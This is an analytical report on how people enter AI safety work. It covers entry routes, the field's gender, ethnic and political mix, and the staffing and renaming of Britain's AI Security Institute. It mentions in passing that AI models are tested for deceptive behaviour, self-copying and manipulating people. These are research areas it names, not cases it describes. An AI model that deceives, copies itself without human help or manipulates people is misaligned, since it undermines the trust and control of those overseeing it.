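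Kidd makes the same point about research. Applications to MATS grew by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25%, close to the 26% from McAleese's totals. McAleese thanks Kidd for sharing data on AI safety organisations, so the two may have used some of the same information, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### What influenced people before 2023

The most detailed evidence on routes comes from the 2023 Coefficient Giving survey in which about 60% of respondents credited a field-building project. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the funder, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so some may have worked on pandemics rather than AI. They included employees of AI companies, staff at important research, policy and field-building organisations,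 and promising people early in their careers.

One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path. It offered no list to choose from, and some people gave answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Bergal's team then sorted the answers into groups by hand. These are some of the results:

| Influence | Share of respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
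| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| EA Forum | 3% | 11 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 2% | 5 |

Nearly all the top influences on the list belong to or grew out of EA or the rationalist community. The percentages can't be added together, because one person could name a university group, a conference and 80,000 Hours. The list also doesn't show how people first encountered the subject. Someone might have found it through a newspaper article and only later joined the group that changed their plans.

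A more serious problem with the survey is how Bergal's team found respondents. Bergal describes the sampling as ad hoc, and some names came from field-building organisations themselves. The team wanted people who were doing work it valued or might do so in future, and it used the results partly to judge its own grants. A funder that meets people through EA networks will tend to survey people who entered through them. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought that funder's projects to mind, and the 60% are those who named something Bergal's team was funding.

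The survey describes well how one well-connected group entered, mostly between 2020 and 2022, but it can't describe the entrants of 2026. MATS and BlueDot's course rank near the bottom because they were new and small, and they would surely rank higher today. AISI had not yet hired anyone in the years the answers mostly cover.

Bergal also asked a handful of people to tell the story of how they got in. Bergal picked these people, and they have all done well, so their stories can't show how common each route is. They do show how little of it was planned:

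- Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how models work internally, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14. Nanda later joined Cambridge's EA group but still expected to go into finance, until a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed that.
- Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. Eight years later, after a personal grant and a place on MATS, he started Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.
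- Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours by searching the internet for career advice before university, then joined Oxford's EA group, argued about AI with friends there and did two fellowships.
- Max Nadeau decided at school that human-level AI was coming, without knowing that anybody worked on the problem. Meeting Harvard's AI safety community led to a workshop in California, where Nadeau planned to spend three days and stayed for six weeks.

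In most of these cases, the person was interested before any programme got involved. The programmes often introduced them to people who already did the work and gave them some evidence that it could be a real job. A newcomer who sees an advert for a government post, with a salary and a pension, may need much less of this help.

### The share who come from outside effective altruism

Nobody appears to have measured what share of entrants come from outside EA, either now or in the past. Bergal's impression is that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through EA, and that it is now more common for people to encounter AI safety directly. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to organisations that recruit and train people, so Bergal is well placed to judge but mostly sees people who come through those organisations.

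The other available figures measure slightly different things. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within EA, once looked at how about 200 of its best applicants had heard of it. Some 50–60% had heard of it through the EA community, another 10–15% through AI safety or EA programmes, and 5–10% through LessWrong or 80,000 Hours. One would expect this of an EA fund, and the sample leaves out people who never applied because they already had a salary from a government or a university.

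MATS's application form for summer 2026 could have produced better data, because it asked about earlier involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programmes. But a fault in the form opened the wrong follow-up questions, so much of the detail about particular courses and programmes is unreliable, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026). MATS has not published how many of its applicants identify with EA, and BlueDot and 80,000 Hours don't seem to have published this for their users either. Surveys of the EA movement can't fill the gap, because they don't reach people with no connection to it.

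Even in a good survey, some people would be hard to classify. Kaufman worried about superintelligence from an early age and then joined a student group devoted to AI safety rather than EA. In one sense, this is the direct route that Bergal describes. But Coefficient Giving funds many such groups, so someone who entered this way might not count as an outsider if outsiders were defined by funding.

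McAleese's totals, 400 people in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, allow a rough calculation. If everyone in the field in 2022 had come through EA or the rationalist community and stayed, there would have been 700 newcomers by 2025. If half of the newcomers were outsiders, outsiders would make up only about a third of the field. Nearly four in five newcomers would have to be outsiders for outsiders to make up half of it.

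Neither assumption is quite right, because some of the 400 were academics with no particular tie to EA, and some people will have left. McAleese's lists also leave out many of the officials, lawyers and professors who now spend part of their time on AI risk. With them included, outsiders could already be the majority.

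## How diverse are the people who enter?

People entering AI safety are still mostly men, but by a smaller margin than among existing researchers. Women made up about 31% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026, while a 2024 survey of alignment researchers found nearly nine men for every woman. There is much less evidence on nationality, ethnicity, age, profession and politics, and nobody seems to have published figures on some of these for recent entrants.

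### Gender

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, ran the 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people active in EA but not in technical alignment. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The EA sample had about two men for every woman.

Among alignment researchers with less than six months' experience, the ratio of men to women was closer to five to one, which might mean that the field was starting to change. But only about a quarter of the sample, some 30 people, had been doing this work for a year or less. AE Studio put the ratio in that group at about eight to one, so only three or four of them can have been women.

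One reader suspected that the whole sample was junior, because busy senior people would not fill in a questionnaire from a company they had barely heard of. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is good evidence that most of them were real researchers, but not that they were senior, since people with little more than a year's experience can still be junior and there may have been only one respondent from each of those organizations. If the reader was right, and if newcomers are less male than senior researchers, the ratio of men to women among senior staff was even higher than nine to one.

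MATS responded with its own figures. In winter 2023–24 it had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve among its mentors. The mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, so their ratio gives some idea of the gender balance among established researchers. MATS also reported that its applicants went from 4.6 men per woman that winter to 2.6 for summer 2024, and took this as a sign of a large recent change. The summer 2024 figure is doubtful, because MATS's later analysis leaves out that cohort, saying MATS "didn't collect demographics" for it.

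The later analysis, MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, has the best recent data on who is trying to enter. These percentages come from its counts of applicants who stated their gender:

| Cohort | Applicants who stated their gender | Women among them | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 56 (21%) |
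| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 68 (31%) |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Women's share of applicants to MATS rose in every round. Their share of those who passed, meaning those who met the mentors' standard, went up and down, as expected with such small numbers. Over the four cohorts together, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, a difference that could easily be chance. MATS had to estimate who met the standard in the first two cohorts.

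The main weakness of the gender figures is that they leave out nearly four in ten of the summer 2026 applicants, who did not answer. If women were more willing than men to state their gender, 31% is too high an estimate of the share of women.

The wider AI industry looks similar. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* reports that women took 26% of new AI roles in 2025, against half of new jobs outside AI. The Persistent, using the same LinkedIn research, reports that women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies but made up only 18% of hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which AI labs commonly give to researchers and engineers. MATS's recent intake therefore has about the gender mix one would expect of a programme that recruits mostly from computing. If AE Studio's sample was at all typical, the AI safety field in 2024 was much more male than that.

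Policy work probably attracts more women than technical work does. Among 719 applicants from 2024 and early 2025, MATS found that interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers, skewed most towards men, while interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. MATS suggested that this reflects what people had studied, since men make up around 80% of software engineers and physicists, and women around 60% of people in the humanities. But these people were applying to a mostly technical programme, and nobody appears to have counted the men and women who work in AI policy organisations.

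Women made up 26% of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, down from 29% two years earlier. Their share of MATS applicants rose over a similar period. This is what we would expect if the field were recruiting more people from outside effective altruism, though a survey of members and a set of applications are not very comparable.

### From intake to senior staff

A more mixed intake takes years to reach the senior ranks. In an invented example, a field has 100 senior staff, 10 of them women. Every year a tenth of the senior staff leave, men and women at the same rate, and ten people who entered the field five years earlier replace them. The intake used to be 10% women and has just risen to 30%.

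The number of senior women stays at 10 for five years, because everyone promoted in that time entered under the old ratio. In the sixth year, three of the ten people promoted are women and one senior woman leaves, so the number rises to 12. After ten years it is about 18, still far short of 30.

The delay should be shorter than in the example, because AI safety is growing fast and keeps creating new senior posts. But it could be longer if women leave the field at a higher rate than men, or if organisations fill their senior posts from the AI industry, where women hold 13% of executive roles, according to HR Brew. Recent figures for MATS's mentors would help to show which is happening, but the latest available seems to be the twelve-to-one ratio, which is almost three years old.

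### Country and ethnicity

There is no good figure for the ethnicity of recent entrants. MATS asks applicants about race but warns that the results are hard to interpret, because most groups are small and many answers are missing for winter 2025–26. The 2024 EA Survey, which covers only people in effective altruism, found that 75% of respondents were white and 10% Asian. The white share had fallen slowly from 83% in 2018.

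Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, written by advisers who help professionals move into AI safety, acknowledges that people can perceive the field as white and male-dominated. A reporter at a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 saw a crowd of mostly men, "nearly all white". The crowd was at most a couple of hundred people in one city, and protesters are a different group from researchers.

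Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of entrants by country either. Job locations probably matter a lot. BlueDot teaches online but has most of its staff in San Francisco and London, and MATS offers senior researchers office space in Berkeley, London or Washington, according to its *We build the field of AI safety*. Someone in Nairobi or Delhi can take a first course from home, but will often need a visa for the next step.

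### Age, seniority and profession

Most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were under 30, while most of the EAs it surveyed were over 30. The average age in the EA Survey rose from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024. Recent joiners were about 28 when they first got involved, compared with about 25 in the early years. There is no similar series of age data for AI safety.

The field may be young partly because younger researchers were easier to persuade. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examined a summer 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers and found that those with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from human-level AI than their seniors did. It also cites interviews with nearly 100 researchers, of whom only 39% had heard of AI alignment. The survey and interviews took place before ChatGPT, and before Hinton and Bengio made the subject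 respectable, so the gap in opinion between junior and senior researchers may well have narrowed.

Pay is another barrier for older people. MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week for 10 to 12 weeks, which suits a student better than someone with a mortgage. In 2026 it added a residency for senior researchers that lasts six months to two years and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. This suggests MATS thinks the field is short of senior people, but the residency is too new to have eased any shortage.

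Programmes mostly describe their entrants' professions without counting them. BlueDot advertises its technical course to machine-learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals, but does not publish how many of each take it. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes fellows from "a variety of disciplines", some at the start of their careers and others established, but gives no numbers. ERA, another fellowship, lists in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* a Harvard doctoral student in applied physics who models the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes, and a Cambridge doctoral student studying how language models might manipulate people. Fellows like these come from varied disciplines, but their careers vary much less. No programme's published figures show what share of its entrants are lawyers, security specialists or officials.

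MATS's scoring rules favour applicants whose experience is relevant to the research they want to do. On its empirical track, research skills make up half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplies that half by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Someone with 8 out of 10 on everything would therefore score 8.0 with a directly relevant background and 6.4 with a distant one. This is reasonable for a programme that wants results within twelve weeks, but it will also keep out some of the people researchers say they want. Over 55% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary. Their suggestions included psychology, neuroscience, law and sociology.

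### Political outlook

Very few survey respondents are conservative. Of the roughly 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, only four called themselves conservative, and about 55% said they were progressive to some extent. Effective altruists lean further left. In AE Studio's EA sample about 80% were progressive and two people were conservative, while in the 2024 EA Survey 70% were on the left, 12% in the centre, 7% libertarian and 4.5% on the right.

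EA may also lose its few right-leaning members faster than its left-leaning ones. Of 79 people who placed themselves right of centre in the 2022 survey, the researchers could find only 12 (15%) in the 2024 data, compared with about 25% of those on the left or centre left. Some of the people they couldn't find may still be in EA but have skipped the 2024 survey or used a different email address.

There seem to be no newer figures for AI safety itself, so we can't tell whether the attention the field has received in 2026 has brought in more conservatives. It would be useful to know, because a field with hardly any conservatives may struggle to narrow the partisan gap in concern about AI.

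### The people most affected by AI

Another complaint is that the field is missing the people AI already harms. Transformer's spring 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists first-generation graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for very low pay. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that a movement should put such people at its centre because they "are going to fight the hardest". Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for AI safety content creators, asked how researchers who leave out people like him can know what he feels.

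Transformer supports the point with a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. In June 2025, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Its press release for the results, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), states that "Women are 2.2 times more concerned about AI than men", but doesn't give the question or the two percentages, so it is hard to know what is 2.2 times as large. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Seismic staff and others, describes women and people on lower incomes only as "substantially more concerned".

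Other polls also find that women are more worried than men, but mostly by smaller margins. Pew Research Center (2025) found this in some of the countries it polled, including Britain, where 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Blue Rose Research (2026) found hardly any difference among Americans, with 43% of women and 39% of men pessimistic about AI's future. The only gap close to Seismic's is in optimism about the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that 36% of men and 18% of women in California thought AI would improve the state's economy, though more women also answered "don't know". Women are probably somewhat more worried about AI than men, but these polls don't support treating a ratio of 2.2 as typical.

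Worry about AI doesn't necessarily make someone want to work on catastrophic risk either. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. They argue that most people turn away from reminders of death, and that those already in AI safety are unusual because they don't. If they are right, even a field that welcomed everyone would not look like the general public, because the subject itself would put many people off.

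How much the complaint matters depends on which harm is at issue. A moderator in Nairobi knows things about moderation work that nobody in Berkeley does, and has a strong claim to be heard on how AI companies treat their contractors. If AI killed everyone, though, no group would be "the most affected". Many questions fall in between. People in different positions could reasonably disagree, for example, about how much risk to accept in return for cheaper medicine, or who should control very powerful systems.

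### Should diversity be an aim?

Some field-builders are already trying to bring more women into AI safety. BlueDot Impact and Successif held an evening workshop in London for women and people of marginalised genders, titled *An ambitious plan to get women into AI Safety*. *Announcing Athena*, an EA Forum post about a programme for women in alignment research, makes a longer case for such efforts, and its comments contain one of the more careful arguments about whether that case is sound.

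Athena argued that more women would mean better research. A commenter checked the four sources it cited and found them weak. One was a magazine article with examples such as male researchers neglecting how drugs affect women's bodies, which has no obvious counterpart in the study of neural networks. Two were studies, neither of which was randomised or had a control group. The first examined a single group project by seven women, and the second reported that 74 participants in a women-in-science programme had liked it. The last source was a quotation from Oxfam without supporting research.

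The commenter was right that this is poor evidence, but the claim could still be true. In AE Studio's survey, which is more specific to alignment, women were slightly less inclined than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and more inclined to want other disciplines involved. But with nine men for every woman, the sample of 125 included only about a dozen women. Even if the difference is real, it shows that men and women in the field think somewhat differently, not that a mixed team would make fewer mistakes.

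The argument from legitimacy is about politics rather than research quality. AI safety organisations want laws that would bind everyone, so legislators and the public may reasonably ask whom these organisations speak for. McCoy argues that Congress will act on AI in some form anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Transformer concedes that there are "no hard numbers" to show that a more diverse field would find it easier to get AI regulation passed. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk and will damage the expert credibility that is one of the field's main assets. The legitimacy argument mainly supports a broad coalition of campaigners and voters, and bears much less on who should do interpretability research.

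If capable women stay away because they feel unwelcome, the field loses good researchers, whether or not mixed teams think better. Another commenter on Athena's post wrote that "we need everyone we can get". MATS's data fit this argument fairly well. Women's share of applicants rose by seven percentage points, and women passed about as often as men over the whole period, so there is no sign that the extra applicants were weaker. But MATS has so few places that more applicants can raise the standard of those chosen without adding researchers to the field.

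The usual reply is that programmes should select for skill and for agreement about the risk, since a person's gender or background has no obvious bearing on whether they can do safety research. Selecting for skill hardly conflicts with the talent-pool argument, which is about who applies rather than who gets in. It also assumes that programmes can measure skill well. MATS (2026) found that, in three consecutive cohorts, its standard coding test predicted who would get a place but not how highly mentors later rated them. Everything on the application form together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. These predictions are weak partly because mentors only rate people who got in, who already resemble one another. Even so, a programme often can't tell which of two similar applicants will be better.

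Selecting for agreement is harder to reconcile with diversity. MATS scores applicants on "ToC alignment". ToC probably stands for "theory of change", an account of how the work would reduce the risk. MATS calls the score a cheap and effective screen, but it judged such measures mainly by whether research teams wanted the applicant, not by whether the applicant went on to do good research. The score can screen out people who think loss of control is a fantasy, and who are therefore unlikely to spend three months working hard to prevent it. But it can also turn away people who accept the danger and have an unfamiliar idea of what to do about it, and they may have the most to add.

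## How did British civil servants come to work on AI safety?

British officials seem to have come to AI safety mostly through ordinary postings. In 2023 the government set up a body to study the most advanced AI systems and moved civil servants there, much as it had moved them to work on Covid and the war in Ukraine. They worked beside specialists from AI companies, universities and non-profits, some of whom had come from the older AI safety community.

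### From taskforce to institute

The body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The taskforce had an initial £100 million, according to a government announcement cited in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. According to the announcement's title, the taskforce would help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, so its purpose at first was wider than studying dangers.

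By September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its mission was to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most capable models. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had started with little expertise. In June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years' experience between them. The report gives no headcount, so they could have been five veterans or twenty recent PhD graduates.

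In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It also had over £15 million for outside grants and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave a similar staff figure in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. McAleese had counted only 50 technical staff there in 2025, so either AISI doubled in about a year or, more likely, it grew by less than that and McAleese's count was low. AISI doesn't seem to publish how many people work on its policy and operations, so it is hard to say what share of the whole institute are career officials.

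AISI's powers have not grown in the same way. In November 2024 it reported that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that it still had no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

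AISI also has to answer to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that a select committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet the institute. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### Officials and specialists

The taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street after running the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that, Ilott had led teams working on Brexit and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. In its report, the taskforce praised Ilott for being good at recruiting and shaping teams, and mentioned no background in AI. By August 2026 Ilott was a director general, one of the most senior ranks in the civil service, and was about to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed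 to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Nate Burnikell's career followed a similar pattern. The government's biographical page *Nate Burnikell* begins with a summer internship for undergraduates from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, then the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate training scheme. Burnikell then worked in a supply chain unit of the government's Covid taskforce and on the taskforce that set up Homes for Ukraine, a scheme to support Ukrainians displaced by the war, before becoming head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce.

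At AISI, Burnikell rose to deputy director of the research unit, setting its research strategy and leading its technical teams, and later became chief strategy officer. In November 2026, Burnikell and Henry de Zoete signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors.

Ilott and Burnikell had both worked on urgent programmes that cut across several departments. The British civil service has long moved its generalists from subject to subject, and someone who has set up one emergency unit knows how to get money, staff and a minister's attention for the next. Recruits to AI safety usually read the arguments instead, find them convincing and then look for a job. Official biographies would not normally mention a student society, though, so either official may have had an earlier interest in AI or effective altruism.

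Some officials already knew a lot about AI. Adam Beaumont, who was AISI's interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government's page *Adam Beaumont* says he had led an AI research lab and managed crises during major terrorist incidents.

The specialists came from outside government. The taskforce's early researchers included people who had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three existing AI safety organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept a post at Oxford. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons in September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr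 Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

By November 2026 AISI's careers page listed Gal as its former research director and Geoffrey Irving, who had previously led a team in the AI industry, as its former chief scientist. Including Leung, three senior technical leaders had left or stepped back from their posts within about three years. Burnikell had been there since the taskforce. Four people are too few to show that officials stay longer than specialists, and Ilott moved on too. But it would not be surprising if officials did stay longer, because specialists can usually earn more elsewhere and AISI hired some of them under rules meant for temporary appointments.

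### Hiring without open competition

By law, the civil service must choose staff on merit, after a fair and open competition. A department normally advertises the job, judges every candidate against the same criteria and appoints the best one. This stops ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends, but it can take months. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the commission, which regulates this hiring, in 2024 because the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

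Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition on either of two grounds. The needs of the civil service may justify it, or it may allow someone to take part in a government employment initiative. AISI's case rested on the needs of the service. It led to a pilot of what the commission calls "Class Approvals", which worked roughly like this:

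1. DSIT made a business case that the team had an urgent goal and that the rest of government did not have the AI skills it needed.
2. The commission approved a class of appointments, with limits on the type of role and on how AISI could recruit for it.
3. AISI hired a small number of people within those limits, using several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI reported regularly on its hiring, and the commission checked that it had kept to the conditions.
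5. Once the commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use.

The commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it does not name. It also publishes all the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, roughly the rank of director, but this probably leaves out most of the researchers.

This account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme, and it includes a warm quotation from Leung, who benefited from it. It omits how many people AISI hired this way, how long each appointment took, and how the recruits compared with people who came through open competition. According to the regulator, exceptions are for getting specialist skills "for a fixed period", so an AI researcher hired under one is a government employee but not a permanent civil servant. Anyone counting the civil servants who work on AI safety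 would need to separate these two groups.

Exceptions also carry a risk in AI safety because so much hiring there depends on personal acquaintance. Without an open advertisement, an employer is more likely to hire someone it has already heard of. It can confirm through several tough interviews that this person is good, but not that they are better than someone it had never heard of. The risk is smaller if the AI Security Institute fills most of its jobs openly, and it does advertise many of them. In November 2026 it described a process for technical roles with a CV, a short written statement, one or two skills tests and two to four interviews.

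AISI also competes for specialists by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their basic salary, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it still pays less than private companies. It can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. Its other staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which usually exclude Americans, for example, unless they have settled status in Britain or some other qualifying tie.

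### Training, and what gets in the way

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, developed training with a colleague that has reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's interview with him, *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Such training is meant to give officials a basic understanding of what the most advanced models can do. The civil service employs roughly half a million people, so 400 is less than one in a thousand. The interview does not cover how long the course was or what participants did afterwards.

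Most of the civil servants who took the training probably went back to their old jobs and so did not enter the field in the usual sense. The training could still be valuable, because an official in the health or energy department who can tell a serious warning about AI from a silly one may do more good there than as another analyst at AISI.

Wallich also described several obstacles to building expertise inside government:

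- **Promotion.** Rigid structures frustrate staff. A researcher at an AI company can often get a rise for doing better research, whereas a civil servant may have to apply for a different job.
- **Security clearance.** Experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. AISI's careers page states that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires at least ten.
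- **Name-blind recruitment.** Hiding applicants' names and using standardised panels can make unusual technical talent harder to spot, presumably because assessors can't look up a candidate's papers or code.

The case against name-blind recruitment is weaker than the other two. Employers hide names to reduce bias, and the established alignment field had about nine men for every woman in 2024. A panel that recognises candidates' names can more easily pick people who are already well known, and those people are mostly men. AISI could hide names at the first stage and look at published work later, though in a small field the work may reveal who wrote it.

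AISI has removed a smaller barrier by telling applicants for non-technical jobs that they don't need to describe a situation, a task, an action and a result, in that order. Civil service interviewers often expect this format, but someone from a university or a start-up may never have heard of it.

Wallich has since left government for the non-profit Constellation, where he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers, and mentors people in Britain and the United States. One case doesn't show how common such moves are, but if more officials follow, government could supply staff to the rest of the field as well as hiring researchers from it.

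### The dispute over effective altruism

Complaints about effective altruists' influence in British politics began before the taskforce had built its research team. In April 2023, five months after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Tiratelli (2023) attacked that influence in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*. Politico later reported concerns about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the journalistic non-profit The Citizens set out a more detailed case in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) and in an article for the news site Byline Times, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

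The article described the backgrounds of several people connected with the taskforce. Paul Christiano, a member of its advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, he worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. David Krueger, who was helping to plan the taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies, according to the article, and had mentored people for 80,000 Hours.

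Other complaints were about ties to companies. Google had given about $10 million in total to Mila, the research institute Yoshua Bengio founded. Two founders of DeepMind had invested in a company co-founded by Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair. The Citizens feared that people with such ties would favour private interests and draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

Christiano was the only one of the board's seven initial members whom the article called an effective altruist. He had close links to the movement, and the taskforce's partners also included the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, an offshoot of his own non-profit. Three other board members came from national security: the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser with 18 years in the civil service, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The article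 discusses none of these three.

The taskforce promised in its progress report that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and its usual rules on the jobs people take when they leave. The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, but DSIT did not respond to their questions.

The appointments also made practical sense. The department had one frontier researcher and needed outside experience in testing models, much of which was in AI companies and EA-funded non-profits in 2023. ARC Evals, for example, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. This didn't remove the conflict of interest, because the best person available to test a model can still have a biased view of which risks deserve the government's money.

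The article's main weakness is that it documents relationships without showing that they changed any decision. To show undue influence, The Citizens would have needed a case in which the taskforce chose differently because of its advisers. Sunak also publicly described AISI's remit as ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. A Labour government formally dropped bias only in 2025, citing crime and national security. The outcome that critics of effective altruism had feared therefore came about, at least in part, under ministers who gave quite different reasons for it.

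The worry about companies has lasted. In 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned how Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. AISI has a similar problem, because it can only test models that companies agree to share, and some of its specialists used to work for those companies.

### From "safety" to "security"

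Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would gain a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said the department was dealing with elsewhere. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle's ministerial statement of the same day as the letter, described the serious risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

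Some experts were unhappy. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that nobody would now tackle a range of harms the government had promised to address. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

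The table below compares AISI's descriptions of its own work before and after the renaming, which is one way to check how much changed. The earlier list comes from AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published three months before the renaming. The later list combines the research areas on AISI's website in mid-2026 with the teams on its vacancies page in October 2026. The last two rows add what Kyle announced in 2025.

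| Area of work | November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous AI | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on society | Yes | Yes, including human influence and resilience |
| Alignment and control | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Crimes such as fraud | Not listed | New team announced |
| Bias and discrimination | Not listed | Ruled out as a focus |

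Kyle was wrong to say "always", since Sunak had explicitly included bias in 2023. But AISI had removed bias from the description of its main work before the name changed, although some research on it may have come under "effects on society". The critics were right that the promise to cover bias was gone, but the renaming probably confirmed a choice AISI had already made.

Work on loss of control seems to have survived, and may have grown. In his letter, Kyle cited a warning from an international report led by Bengio that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In October 2026 AISI was recruiting for its alignment team, and its homepage featured a study of how AI models persuade people alongside one on cyber-attacks. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT still described AISI's subject as "AI safety and security research".

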